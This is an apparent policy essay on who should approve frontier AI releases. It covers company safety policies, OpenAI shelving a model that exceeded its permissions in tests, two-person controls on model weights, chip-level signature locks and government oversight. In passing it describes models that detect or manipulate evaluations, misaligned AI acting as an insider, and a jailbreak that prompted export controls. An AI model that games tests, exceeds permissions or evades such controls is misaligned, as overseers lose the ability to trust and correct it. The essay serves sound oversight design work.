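In April 2026 Anthropic clarified that its new policy leaves it free to pause in any circumstances, but the policy's freedom to pause does not oblige it to do so. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) calls a pause in AI development infeasible and undesirable. He does want the industry to slow down, and he writes that Anthropic would stop if it ever came to believe AI couldn't be built safely.

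In April 2025, OpenAI reserved the option to release a model that posed a "critical risk" if a rival had already released a similar one, according to Fortune (2025). It had previously ruled out releasing anything above "medium risk". If several companies have clauses like this, the first risky release can relax the rules at all of them, even though each would have preferred that no company release such a model.

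Smaller amendments can matter as much as a dropped pledge. Anthropic counts a model as "highly capable" once it could replace all the company's researchers at a competitive cost, or once AI has probably helped to double the pace of progress. In July 2026 the company specified that steady progress does not meet the second condition, even if progress would have been far slower without AI. Anthropic argued that a steady trend might continue, and that the threshold is meant to detect a dramatic acceleration. The definition is reasonable, but Anthropic set the threshold itself, and crossing it triggers duties for the company, including the promise to delay when ahead.

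These policies sometimes need to change. Anthropic has published nine editions of its policy since September 2023, and some changes fixed rules that worked badly. For example, an early requirement to test models every three months led teams to favour frequent tests over thorough ones. The Air Force also rewrites its nuclear rules, but there the technicians and launch crews who must follow the rules don't write them.

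A rule is harder to weaken when someone outside the company is a party to it. OpenAI can rewrite its Preparedness Framework on its own, but not its agreements with two attorneys general. Anthropic could get part of this benefit by requiring the trust's consent, not just its advice, for any change that weakens a commitment.

### OpenAI's decision to shelve a model

In September 2026, OpenAI held back a model without anyone outside the company forcing it to. *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (Reuters, 2026) relays a report that the company shelved the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October, after the model did not reliably stay within its permissions in internal tests.

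OpenAI made this decision itself. Under its framework, the leadership could decide after hearing from the advisers, and no outside body had to agree. Because delaying a new model is expensive, the case is some evidence against the cynical view that a company will release anything that sells. Anthropic also delayed its Mythos model. Amodei has named that delay among the decisions that cost his company something, and Mowshowitz agrees that those decisions had a substantial cost.

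But the Astra case tests only whether a company will act on bad results when its leaders find them convincing. It doesn't show what would have happened if the advisers had wanted to stop the release and the leaders had not. A second approver is meant for that situation, and a public record of such a disagreement would be much more informative than another voluntary delay.

A company that shelves a release also still has the model and can release it later under the same procedure, perhaps after fixing the fault or because a competitor has released something similar. Deciding not to sell a model doesn't by itself prevent the company from using it internally, where a model that exceeds its permissions could do damage on the company's own systems.

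### Approvers have to judge evidence

Launch officers can authenticate an order by checking its codes, but no comparable check can show that an AI model is safe. Approvers have to judge what the model can do, how well its safeguards will hold, what millions of users will try, and whether the benefits justify the remaining risk.

The tests that inform these decisions can underestimate a model's abilities. In 2024 Anthropic reviewed its first year under the policy and found that some of its evaluations had lacked basic techniques for bringing out a model's full abilities, such as letting it reason step by step. A model tested without them can look less dangerous than it is. The company thought the risk of a serious underestimate was low.

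In February 2026 Anthropic determined that its model Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed a threshold for automating AI research. It acknowledged that ruling this out with confidence was becoming increasingly difficult and required more subjective assessments than it would like. The company also warns in its current policy that models may increasingly be able to detect and manipulate tests, and that AI systems may one day do much of the analysis in a risk assessment. An approver would then have to consider whether an AI system had distorted the evidence, a concern that does not arise with nuclear warheads.

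Two careful approvers can therefore read the same result and disagree. Suppose, using invented figures, that one model in 20 is dangerous, and that releasing a dangerous one does 99 times as much harm as releasing a safe one does good. Releasing is then worthwhile only if the chance of danger is below 1 per cent. A test wrongly raises an alarm for one safe model in ten. This model passes. If *s* is the share of dangerous models that the test catches, the chance that the model is dangerous anyway is

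P(dangerous | passed) = 0.05 × (1 − *s*) / [0.05 × (1 − *s*) + 0.95 × 0.9].

An approver who believes the test catches 90 per cent of dangerous models calculates a risk of 0.6 per cent and should approve the release, while one who believes it catches 80 per cent calculates 1.2 per cent and should refuse. Both have reasoned correctly, but they disagree about how well the test works, which nobody can know precisely without having seen many dangerous models.

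An extra approver who reads the same report adds no evidence, but a second test can. In the example, suppose a second test also catches 80 per cent of dangerous models and its errors are independent of the first test's. If the model passed both, the chance that it is dangerous would fall from 1.2 to about 0.3 per cent. A company with money for one more safeguard may therefore do better to add a different kind of test than another approver.

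AI approvers have a big advantage over launch crews because they have more time. The technology doesn't force a decision within two minutes, and a company can usually wait for another test. Competitors, customers and investors do put pressure on the company to hurry, but its board can resist that pressure, while a missile's flight time sets a deadline that a president can't change.

### The case for one decision-maker

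If the evidence is uncertain, there is a good argument for giving the decision to one person who has to answer for it. When five people sign, each can assume that the others read the report carefully, a problem Scott Sagan described as social shirking. If the release then goes badly, shareholders and regulators can't easily tell whose judgment failed. A single named executive has a strong reason to read the report, and the board knows whom to dismiss.

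The executive also has the advantage of knowing more. The head of an AI company hears about its models every day, while a trustee or outside director may see a summary a few times a year. An approver who doesn't understand the tests is like the unqualified partner in a no-lone zone, and may approve whatever the experts recommend. An approver who would be blamed for a disaster but get no credit for a useful product may instead refuse too often, and the patients or businesses who would have benefited from the model have no vote.

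One person can also act faster in an emergency. If people start using a released model to break into hospitals' computers, one person should be able to switch it off without waiting for a committee to approve.

These arguments strongly support having someone in charge, but they do little to justify letting that person release a model over everyone's objections. The executive who knows the most usually also has the most to gain. An executive who is honest but too optimistic will make the same error each time, and firing that executive afterwards won't retrieve published weights. The argument about speed applies to stopping a model but rarely to releasing one.

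A company can have a single accountable decision-maker and still give someone else a veto. The chief executive would decide whether to propose a release and would answer for the result. A second person, whom the chief executive couldn't dismiss, would have staff able to check the tests and could refuse consent by giving written reasons. Either of them alone could order a model withdrawn. This would make a model easier to stop than to release, the same bias the Air Force builds into its launch software.

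Anthropic is closest to this arrangement, since it already names two people who decide. It would have to state that a release needs both people's approval, and give the board or the trust, instead of the chief executive, the power to dismiss the Responsible Scaling Officer. OpenAI would have to require the board committee's consent for the riskiest models, so that a release could not go ahead just because the committee had failed to object in time.

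## Technical locks on AI models and chips

A rule that two people must approve a release gives little protection if one engineer can copy the model weights alone. Likewise, a rule about who may approve a training run works only if someone can stop an unapproved one. Technical locks could help with both problems. At least one developer already controls access to weights with dual authorization, the computer-security form of the two-person rule, but chips that prevent a training run from starting until several parties consent have only been proposed.

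### Two people to reach the weights

Under dual authorization, a command runs only after two authorized people approve it. Anthropic's *Frontier Model Security* describes a version, common at large technology companies, in which no employee has standing access to the most important systems. Someone who needs access gives a colleague a business reason, and the colleague grants access for a limited time. Anthropic thinks even small AI developers can do this.

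Much of the protection comes from the time limit. Suppose, using invented figures, that 50 engineers each need access for two hours a week. If all 50 have standing access, a stolen password works at any hour, so the total exposure is 8,400 account-hours a week. If each engineer has access only for the two hours needed, the total is 100.

When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it reported that it had introduced two-party authorization (*Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections*, 2025). The rule covers access to model weights and is one of more than 100 security controls, according to a companion announcement, *Activating ASL3 Protections*. Another control limits how fast data can leave the systems that hold the weights. If a model's weights filled a terabyte and the limit were one megabyte a second (both hypothetical figures), copying them out would take more than 11 days. Staff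 would have that long to notice the theft, much as a coded lock gives security forces time to recover a stolen warhead.

Anthropic designed these protections mainly against attackers who don't work for a government. An earlier edition of its policy, quoted in *Anthropic is probably not meeting its RSP security*, did not cover insiders who worked for a state, or insiders who had access to the weights or could request it. A second approver is the obvious defence against an employee who can request access, but Anthropic did not promise that it would be enough. If colleagues approve every request within seconds, the check is a formality, as most of the required double-checks in the hospital study seem to have been.

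### A standard for resisting governments

*SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) proposes much stricter protection. The preliminary draft, dated March 2026, comes from a non-profit task force that wants AI companies to be able to reach "Security Level 5", a term from a 2024 report by the research organisation RAND, by 2028 or 2029. At this level, a company could plausibly defeat a state-backed operation equivalent to 1,000 people working for years, with expertise years ahead of public knowledge and a budget of up to $1 billion. The task force mainly has in mind a company close to automating AI research, whose model would be worth stealing even if the company never sold access to it.

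The draft builds on the US National Institute of Standards and Technology's catalogue of security controls, which lets each organisation choose which commands need dual authorization. Thiergart and colleagues tell companies to concentrate on operations involving their most sensitive models and the cryptographic keys that protect them. For any operation on the weights, at least one approver must be a custodian from the highest of five vetting levels, and software must enforce the rule. The catalogue also suggests rotating the approvers to make collusion less likely, and warns that waiting for a second approval can be dangerous in an emergency.

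The physical rules closely resemble those of a no-lone zone. Two people from the highest vetting level must be present at all times in the rooms that house the protected network, and everyone else needs an escort. The company rescreens these custodians every 13 months.

The two-person rule depends on screening. Thiergart and colleagues acknowledge in their draft that a private company can't investigate its staff as thoroughly as a government can, and they think companies may need official help. An attacker with years to prepare and a billion dollars could plausibly recruit or threaten both people.

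The draft therefore includes safeguards that would still work if both approvers were dishonest. A physical limit on outgoing data should prevent theft of the weights even if other measures fail. Only tested and signed code may run alongside the weights. Connections between sites pass through two encryption devices from different suppliers, so that a flaw in one product doesn't expose the data. This protects well against common-cause failure, since two identical devices would share the same flaw.

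Thiergart and colleagues also count a misaligned AI model, one that acts against its developer's intentions, as a kind of insider, but they leave specific measures against it for a later edition. If a company used two copies of a model for dual authorization, with one requesting access and the other approving it, both could make the same error or share the same hidden aim, so the second copy's approval would add little protection.

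The draft thanks security chiefs from Anthropic and OpenAI, among others, but says this doesn't imply endorsement. Being thanked is also not evidence that either company meets the standard.

### Splitting a key among several people

Software can enforce a threshold rule (k-of-n) through secret sharing, Blakley and Shamir's method of hiding a code in a random line. Suppose a company encrypts its model weights and wants any two of three officers to be able to recover the key. Real keys are enormous numbers, but this example uses 7.

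The arithmetic is modulo 11, so numbers wrap around to 0 after 10, like the hours on a clock. For example, 13 becomes 2 and 16 becomes 5. A computer chooses a random slope, here 3, and gives each officer a point on the line 7 + 3*x*.

| Officer (*x*) | 7 + 3*x* | Share (modulo 11) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 10 |
| 2 | 13 | 2 |
| 3 | 16 | 5 |

Officers 1 and 2 can recover the key by comparing their shares. Going from 10 to 2 on this clock takes three steps forward, so the line's slope is 3. The key is the line's value at *x* = 0, one place before officer 1, so it is 10 − 3 = 7. Officers 2 and 3 also find a slope of 3, since 5 − 2 = 3. They go back two places from officer 2, subtracting 3 each time, and get 2 − 6 = −4, which is 7 on the clock. Officers 1 and 3 get the same answer.

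With just one share, Officer 1 knows only that the key plus the slope equals 10. The key could be 0 with a slope of 10, or 1 with a slope of 9, and so on. Each of the 11 possible keys fits exactly one slope, and the slope was random, so all 11 remain equally likely. A faster computer wouldn't help, because the share contains no information about the key.

This requires the clock arithmetic. With ordinary whole numbers, officer 2's share would be 13. Twice a whole number is always even, so officer 2 would know the key was odd and could rule out about half the possibilities.

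For a threshold of *k*, the computer replaces the line with a curve that has *k* − 1 random coefficients:

share = *s* + *a*₁*x* + *a*₂*x*² + … + *a*ₖ₋₁*x*^(*k* − 1) (modulo *p*)

Here *s* is the secret and *p* is a prime number larger than both *s* and the number of officers. Any *k* points determine the curve, and fewer than *k* give no information about *s*.

The people holding shares don't need equal power. *Nuclear Command and Control* describes a hypothetical British rule under which, after a prime minister's assassination, two cabinet ministers, three generals, or one minister and two generals could unlock a weapon. Each minister gets a point on a line, and each general gets a point on a plane that contains the line. A company could use the same geometry to let two directors, or one director and two security officers, recover a key.

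Secret sharing doesn't determine who ends up with the shares. The same chapter warns that a commander's death must not leave the deputy holding both halves of a key, and that banks face a similar problem when staff delegate their duties. Secret sharing also protects a key only until people use it, because the computer that combines the officers' shares to decrypt the weights then has the whole key.

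### Signing a particular request

In multi-signature approval, each approver uses their own private key to sign a particular request, such as moving one model to a named data centre. A computer checks each signature with the matching public key and acts only when it has enough valid signatures on the same request. If anyone changes the request, the existing signatures no longer match. The process doesn't require anyone to put a split secret back together.

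Multi-signature approval suits decisions that people make repeatedly, because the signatures record who approved what and approval of one request doesn't authorize the next. It is more like the votes that missile crews send before a launch, while secret sharing is closer to the safe on American submarines, where two groups on shore each know half of the combination.

The methods also fail differently. A thief who copies an encrypted file cannot use it anywhere without enough shares of its key. Multi-signature approval works only on machines that check the signatures, so controlling training this way would require building the check into the computers that do the training.

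### Chips that wait for every signature

*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) describes such a check. Designers would modify AI chips and their software so that a large job starts only after every designated party has signed it. The parties might include regulators, independent auditors or an international body. The proposal covers the riskiest training runs and the riskiest uses of finished models. Sastry and colleagues call it speculative and think only extreme circumstances may justify it. They also disagree among themselves about which of the paper's ideas are desirable.

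They cite permissive action links (PALs) as a precedent and describe them as systems that require several authorized people to unlock a weapon. This description confuses the lock, which checks only the code, with the rules for who holds the code. Unlike a PAL, the proposed chip would itself check each party's signature, which would combine a coded lock with a launch vote.

The distinction affects how much protection a chip lock would give. Sastry and colleagues also discuss a simpler design, closer to a real PAL, in which a regulator periodically renews a digital licence on each chip. The chip would accept any valid licence, so the regulator's internal procedures would determine how many people were needed to issue one.

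Requiring every party's signature gives each of them a veto. Sastry and colleagues write that this spreads power, since no developer could take a very dangerous step alone, but also gives great power to anyone who can block a technical advance. The proposal doesn't settle what happens if a party fails to reply. Counting silence as refusal would let a slow office stop a project without giving a reason, while counting it as consent would mean a run could start although nobody had examined it. Refusal seems the better default for a dangerous run, with deputies who can sign when an approver is ill or away.

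Approvers also need enough information to judge a run, and some of it would be valuable to competitors. Sastry and colleagues suggest limiting what approvers see and studying zero-knowledge proofs, which let someone prove a claim without revealing the data behind it. A developer might prove that a run would stay below an agreed size while keeping its methods secret. But Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, cites earlier research that found these proofs too inefficient for checking large training runs.

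Sastry and colleagues' paper warns of abuse mainly in connection with remote switches that disable chips already in use. A hostile government, a criminal or a misaligned AI system might take control of such a switch, and shutting down computers could endanger people. Central control over computing could also help a government suppress dissent. A lock on starting new training runs seems less dangerous, because refusing a signature would leave existing services running. But this advantage would disappear if the chips also needed permission to run finished models. The paper recommends leaving small-scale computing alone and reviewing any controls regularly.

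### How much of the hardware exists

Ansari, a computer scientist at the University of Chester, rated 20 ways to govern AI through hardware, including these five.

| Mechanism | Ansari's rating | Main gap |
|---|---|---|
| A cloud company refuses a customer's job | Usable now | Doesn't cover a developer's own data centres |
| A chip proves what software it is running | Needs research and development | Nvidia's H100 could do this for one chip, not a large cluster |
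| A chip counts its own calculations | Needs research and development | No tamper-resistant prototype |
| A chip stops when its licence expires | Needs research and development | New chips take years to design and replace old ones |
| A chip starts only with several parties' signatures | Speculative | No prototype, and no agreed way to manage the keys |

Thiergart and colleagues point out that Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips still rely on a separate processor for some of their protection, and that commercial designs don't try to resist physical attacks. A company that wants stronger features must ask for them while the manufacturer is still designing the chip.

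The most developed plan for a general lock is the flexible hardware-enabled guarantee, or flexHEG, which Petrie, Aarne and colleagues outlined for the British research agency ARIA in *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025). A second processor would sit beside the AI chip in a tamper-proof enclosure and check the chip's instructions and data against agreed rules. According to *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025), this processor could accept new rules only if chosen stakeholders had approved them. Ansari reports that the designers are confident some version is feasible but expect early versions to compromise on security.

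Chips have enough space for locks. In another of Petrie's designs, thousands of small locks each control an essential part of the chip and stop it working when their licence runs out. One lock needs about 40,000 transistors, so 10,000 locks would use 400 million, or 0.5 per cent of the 80 billion on an H100.

Time is a more serious problem. Ansari cites an estimate that leading chip companies would need 18 months to four years to develop such hardware, and that wide deployment would take another four years. If work began now, the hardware would not be in wide use until the 2030s, and OpenAI expects to have automated researchers by 2028. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) notes that older chips would keep running for years with few or no guarantees.

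A data centre could enforce a similar rule much sooner. Sastry and colleagues observe that the software managing a data centre can enforce rules, so remote controls don't have to be inside the chip. A cloud company could refuse to start a large job until it had all the signatures. This would work fairly well when a developer rents its computers. A developer that owned the data centre would control the lock itself and could start the job without the signatures, much as Microsoft could test GPT-4 without the joint board's approval because it already had the servers.

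Even purpose-built hardware might not keep out a government that had the chip in its own laboratory. Ansari thinks designers should instead try to make tampering visible, as nuclear inspectors do and as the Air Force does with seals on equipment. This approach would also need inspectors, because a seal is useful only if someone checks it and can act on what they find.

### Why a chip is not like a warhead

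A lock on a chip doesn't stay with the model trained on it the way a PAL stays with a weapon, because a copy of the weights will run on other suitable hardware, including older chips that have no lock. Sastry and colleagues focus on chips because chips are physical objects from a small number of manufacturers, whereas models are easy to share. Their approach is like locking the factory that makes the bomb material instead of locking the bomb.

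Concentrated manufacturing strengthens the comparison with PALs. In 2023 three companies, in Taiwan, South Korea and the United States, dominated the production of advanced chips, so locks could be installed in most new chips at the factory, as they could in American warheads. Ansari warns that this advantage may not last long enough for engineers to finish the locks.

Chips also differ from nuclear weapons in having many legitimate uses. A weapon has only one, so it can stay locked almost all the time without inconveniencing anyone. The same AI chips may run a hospital's software in the morning and a climate simulation in the afternoon, so a lock has to distinguish the jobs that need approval from those that don't. Ansari cites software that identified AI training with 95 per cent accuracy, but in tests where nobody was trying to disguise the work.

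Even that accuracy could cause many false alarms. Suppose the software correctly classifies 95 per cent of both training runs and other jobs, and that one large job in 100 is AI training. Among 10,000 jobs, it would flag 95 of the 100 training runs and 495 of the 9,900 other jobs, so about five out of six flagged jobs would not be training. If half the jobs in a data centre built for AI were training, 95 per cent of the flagged jobs would be too. This supports putting locks on large AI clusters and leaving general scientific computers alone.

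A stricter method blocks all unapproved code. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) describes an authority that would certify particular operations, such as running a named model on a certain kind of server, and chips that would block all other code. Thiergart and colleagues propose a similar rule for the computers that hold a company's most sensitive weights, where few people need to try new programs. If governments applied this rule to all AI chips, researchers would need official permission to test an idea.

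Regulators could instead require signatures only above a certain amount of computing. This is simpler, but computing is an imperfect measure of danger. Sastry and colleagues explain that better methods every year reduce the computing needed for a given ability, and that specialized models can be very capable with little computing. Regulators would have to keep revising the limit, and some dangerous models might never reach it.

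A signature can show that the right people approved a training run, but not what the run will produce. The effects of a nuclear warhead are largely known before anyone unlocks it. By contrast, Hastings-Woodhouse (2025) notes in *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* that new abilities can surprise even a model's developers, and that nobody understands well how training compute relates to performance. She adds that a model could cause serious harm before its training is complete.

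Approvers would therefore do better to approve a run in parts. Hastings-Woodhouse recommends reports at regular intervals, after each set increase in effective computing (which also counts improvements in method), and whenever a model shows a listed dangerous ability. She writes that, as of September 2025, OpenAI's policy called for new tests after every doubling, Anthropic's after a fourfold increase and Google DeepMind's after a sixfold one. If effective computing grew 64-fold, those rules would require six, three and two rounds of tests respectively.

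A chip licence that covered only the next stage of training could make each round of approval binding. The developer would pause, test the partly trained model and show the approvers the results before they signed again.

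## Approval by governments and rival developers

Each nuclear key controls a particular weapon. A British officer at a Thor site could keep a missile on the ground by refusing to turn his key, but America's launch keys could never have stopped a Soviet launch. An AI developer's refusal likewise covers only its own model. If OpenAI's directors hold back a model, Anthropic, Google or a Chinese company can still release another that is just as dangerous. A new frontier developer therefore resembles a new nuclear-armed state more than an extra officer with a key.

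A rule that covers every developer has to come from a government, from several governments together, or from the developers themselves.

### The unilateralist's curse

Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, analysed what happens when any one of several well-meaning people can take a step that affects everyone. Each person estimates the step's net benefit, and some estimates are too high. Because anyone can act alone, the most optimistic person decides for the whole group. They called this the unilateralist's curse, after the "winner's curse" at auctions, where the highest bidder has often overestimated what the goods are worth.

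In 1859, Thomas Austin imported a dozen or two European rabbits to his land in Australia, expecting little harm. Many other people could have done the same and had not, but one person's decision was enough, and the rabbits destroyed large areas of farmland. Bostrom and colleagues also give a nuclear example. Until the late 1970s, probably only four governments knew how a hydrogen bomb worked, and each kept the secret. Staff at the *Progressive* magazine then worked out the mechanism and published it, because they thought secrecy kept nuclear policy from proper public scrutiny. Bostrom and colleagues think it may be too soon to say whether publishing it was a mistake.

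Suppose the step is harmful, and each of *N* people independently has a probability *p* of judging it beneficial. The chance that at least one of them goes ahead is

P = 1 − (1 − *p*)^*N*.

In the paper's main illustration, nobody is selfish or biased towards acting, and each person's estimate is the true value plus a random error drawn from a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. If the true value is −1, one person would go ahead about 16 per cent of the time. With four people, the chance that at least one goes ahead is about half.

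The same arithmetic applies to AI releases. Suppose, using invented figures, that five developers could each release a model with the same new ability. Each has a 10 per cent chance of approving a harmful release and a 90 per cent chance of approving a safe one, and they judge independently.

| Approvals needed | Chance that a harmful release goes ahead | Chance that a safe release goes ahead |
|---|---|---|
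| Any one of five | 41% | Over 99.9% |
| Two of five | 8% | Over 99.9% |
| Three of five | 0.9% | 99% |
| Four of five | 0.05% | 92% |
| All five | 0.001% | 59% |

Developers now mostly operate under the first row of the table. Requiring three approvals would make a harmful release almost 50 times less likely and would block fewer than one in 100 safe releases. Requiring unanimous approval would prevent almost all harmful releases but would also block four in ten safe ones.

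The best number of approvals to require depends on how much harm a release could do. Suppose one proposed release in 20 is harmful. Requiring three approvals is then better than letting anyone act, even if a harmful release does only half as much harm as a safe one does good. Moving from three approvals to five is worthwhile only if a harmful release does about 900 times as much harm as a safe one does good. That might be true of publishing the weights of a model that could help someone start a pandemic, but it seems unlikely for most hosted releases.

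If all five developers rely on the same test, and it passes a harmful model one time in ten, they will all make the same mistake. The chance of a harmful release is then 10 per cent under every rule in the table. When errors are independent, the chance is 41 per cent if any developer may act alone, but less than a tenth of the shared-error figure under a majority vote.

Developers can also resubmit a rejected model. If a harmful release has a 0.9 per cent chance of approval in one majority vote, it has about an 8 per cent chance of approval in at least one of ten independent votes. An approval rule should therefore require developers to present new evidence or correct a fault before they resubmit a model.

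Bostrom and colleagues show that developers could reduce the unilateralist's curse without voting, or even talking to each other, if each demanded stronger evidence before acting. In their model, a person deciding alone should act when the estimated value is above zero. The threshold rises to 0.54 with two people and to 1, the size of a typical error, with four. But these thresholds work as intended only if everyone knows the others are being equally cautious. A developer that suspects its rivals of using a lower threshold has less reason to raise its own.

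### Rivals as approvers

They also suggest a majority vote among everyone able to take the step, with all of them accepting the result. In their model, voting does almost as well as knowing the step's true value. For AI, the five developers would vote on each other's riskiest releases.

Deciding who should vote on a release is hard. A developer might take part and then release its model whatever the result, which would be unfair to those who had agreed to comply. Millions of people would be affected without having a vote. A company that had chosen not to build frontier models because it considered them too dangerous would also have no vote, so optimists about safety would be overrepresented.

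The model also assumes that everyone wants what is best for all, and that a release is equally valuable whoever makes it. But each competitor earns money from its own releases and loses customers to its rivals', so it has a reason to approve its own too easily and oppose theirs. A vote to keep a competitor's product off the market could also break competition law unless a government had authorized the arrangement.

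Giving each rival a veto would be worse. Bostrom and colleagues treat a veto as the unilateralist's curse in reverse, because the most pessimistic member decides. They give the example of the United Nations Security Council, where any of the five permanent members can block a resolution. In the early years, the Soviet Union repeatedly vetoed the admission of new countries. Some vetoes may reflect an honest judgment about the common good and others national interest, and it would be just as hard to tell whether an AI company was vetoing a release for the common good or for its own benefit. OpenAI and Microsoft's joint safety board avoided some of this problem because the companies were partners, though Microsoft still ran its tests without the board's review.

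### What outsiders could do in 2026

Outside checks on AI releases can give someone access to a model, a chance to advise the developer, or a veto. An evaluator with access may discover a serious danger but have no power to stop the release, and an official who can veto releases may stop the wrong model if they have no access to the models themselves.

Under *Executive Order 14409*, which President Trump signed on 2 June 2026, developers can give the US government access to a "covered frontier model" for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models are covered, after a classified assessment of their ability to carry out cyberattacks. Taking part is voluntary, and the order bars officials from treating the section that sets up this review as authority for mandatory licensing or preclearance.

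The government had access to unreleased models before this. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* describes earlier agreements that let a federal standards institute examine major new models from Anthropic and OpenAI before and after release. Those agreements did not cover every frontier company or require the government to publish its results.

The newer arrangement is also secretive. *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer About Its Secretive Frontier AI Framework* (De Mooy, 2026) reported in August that the White House intended to keep the review framework secret. About 100 organisations, chosen by unpublished criteria, had early access to models. In September, *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (Americans for Responsible Innovation, 2026) asked Trump to publish the framework.

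A voluntary review can become hard to refuse. De Mooy thinks developers probably decided that resisting the government would harm them more than complying. OpenAI limited access to GPT-5.6 for two weeks during this period. If she is right, the order gives the government more influence than its text grants, but no company can know in advance how far that influence extends.

On 12 June, ten days after Trump signed the order, the government used a different power, export controls, to restrict Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Hyperdimensional's *Leviathan Waking* explains that the controls covered everyone who was not a "US person", and that Anthropic withdrew both models worldwide because it could not check which of its users were US persons. By some accounts, it also had to stop its own staff from using them because some employees were foreigners.

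The trigger was a jailbreak, a way around Fable's safeguards. According to Sexton (2026), in *Check Before Launch*, a memo for the think tank Third Way, another company found it and alerted officials who had taken no part in the earlier safety evaluations, though other parts of the government had. Anthropic, quoted in Mowshowitz's *American Government Takes Down Claude*, said that US and British government testers, private organisations and its own staff had spent thousands of hours testing the safeguards without finding a universal jailbreak.

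The models were unavailable for 19 days. Sexton writes that the government then lifted the controls without explaining its decision or what had made the models safe. Axios' *Anthropic-U.S. battle highlights AI power struggle* (2026) concluded that the United States now had the power and the will to stop a model, but had not clearly established who should decide or on what evidence.

The export-control order was a real veto, but the government used it after release. It worked only because Anthropic had not published the weights.

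Embedded evaluators are outsiders whose access to a company resembles an employee's. Amodei wrote in November that Anthropic had begun working with them. They may see a model while staff are still training it or using it internally, stages that a review just before release would miss. Their access lets them look and ask questions, but does not by itself let them stop anything.

On 29 September, Trump signed the one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence with the leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, xAI and Nvidia and the president of OpenAI. The six executives promised to have an independent outside auditor or evaluator assess whether their companies' controls work. The auditors can examine safeguards and report faults to a committee of each company's board, which is supposed to ensure that the company fixes them. But Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out that the government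 does not appoint the auditors or prescribe a testing method. Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his 'super intelligence' accord* adds that nobody can enforce the accord in court, and that the head of Microsoft and the founder of Amazon attended the meeting without signing.

The European Union's AI Act gives the European Commission a veto over general-purpose AI models on the EU market. Article 93 lets the Commission ask a company to restrict, withdraw or recall a model, and a company that refuses risks a fine. The Act set August 2026 as the start date for this power. Like the American export controls, the Act does not require approval before a release. It also leaves a company free to sell the model outside the EU or use it in an American laboratory.

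| Outside check | Type | When it applies | Can the company refuse? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Review under Executive Order 14409 | Access | Before release | Yes, legally |
| US export controls | Veto, in effect | In June 2026, after release | No |
| Embedded evaluators at Anthropic | Access | During development and use | Yes, since the commitment is voluntary |
| Auditors under the White House accord | Access and advice | During development and use | Yes, since the accord is not enforceable |
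| EU restriction or recall | Veto over the EU market | Usually after release | Not without risking a fine |

In the table, outsiders who see a model early cannot stop it, and governments that can stop it generally act late. State laws do not yet close this gap. According to Tam's *United States*, a summary of American rules, California requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents, and Illinois will require annual independent audits from 2028. None of these requirements amounts to approval of a release.

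### Proposals for mandatory approval

Anthropic and OpenAI published proposals for federal rules within eight days of each other. Amodei wanted a regulator modelled on the Federal Aviation Administration, which certifies aircraft. Frontier models would have to pass technical tests, and the government could block or reverse the release of any that failed. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* would limit this power to models that pose a significant risk of catastrophic harm, and it warns against giving regulators too much authority.

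OpenAI's *a blueprint for a federal framework* also argues that no single company should decide how fast AI advances, and that democratic governments should set the rules. But the evaluator in OpenAI's proposal cannot block a release, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026). OpenAI offered governments a formal role in examining models, and Anthropic offered them a veto as well.

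In July, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the FRONTIER Act, which takes a middle course. Under the bill, the government would license private auditors. An auditor who found an imminent catastrophic risk would have 72 hours to report it to the secretary of commerce, who could then suspend or restrict the model, even during development.

Sexton objects that the bill does not require anyone to approve a model before release. If the auditor misses the danger or the secretary does nothing, the company can release it. OpenAI's board committee has the same weakness, because a launch goes ahead unless the committee intervenes. Sexton wants an independent evaluation before every frontier release and a ban on releasing any model that fails. Either licensed auditors or the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's testing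 body, could do the evaluations. He considers CAISI's $15 million budget far too small and wants Congress to provide at least $100 million a year.

Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher quoted by Axios, suggests assessing the most capable models inside each company at regular intervals, perhaps every quarter, regardless of when they are released, because a company could misuse an unreleased model or have it stolen. Regular assessments suit the way developers work better than a single approval on launch day. A quarterly schedule could still miss a model that a company trained and used heavily in-house between assessments.

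De Mooy focuses on limiting the reviewers. She would set a maximum time for each review, require written reasons, and let developers appeal to another authority. If a review exceeded that time, the developer could release the model unless the government cited a legal power that justified a longer restriction.

Her rule would prevent officials from stopping a model by doing nothing, but it could also let an overworked agency approve models it had never examined. The right default probably depends on whether the release is reversible. A developer could release a hosted model if the agency missed its deadline, since the developer can still withdraw it. Published weights can't be recalled, so publishing them should require explicit approval.

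The Business Times' *'Beyond our control'* reports that at the end of November, Amodei asked for the government to be able to halt development temporarily for safety reasons, in addition to a test before release. He also wants companies to wait 60 to 90 days before using their latest model to develop its successor. That would give evaluators time to find flaws before they affected the next model. Anthropic delayed the start of its next large training run by at least six weeks.

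Some people think requiring approval is too weak. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026) reports that Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar have a bill to ban AI that is too powerful for people to control. If such systems are as dangerous as they believe, no test result should lead to a release, so an approval process has the wrong purpose.

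None of the federal proposals had become law by late November, and Trump opposes binding rules. In *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, Wiblin expects at least 250 Democrats in the House and 56 in the Senate from January. Four Republican senators would then be enough to reach the 60 votes needed to end debate on a bill. Overriding a presidential veto would take 11 Republican senators and as many as 40 House Republicans. Wiblin thinks narrower measures, such as requiring companies to protect their model weights from theft, have a better chance.

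### One project instead of many

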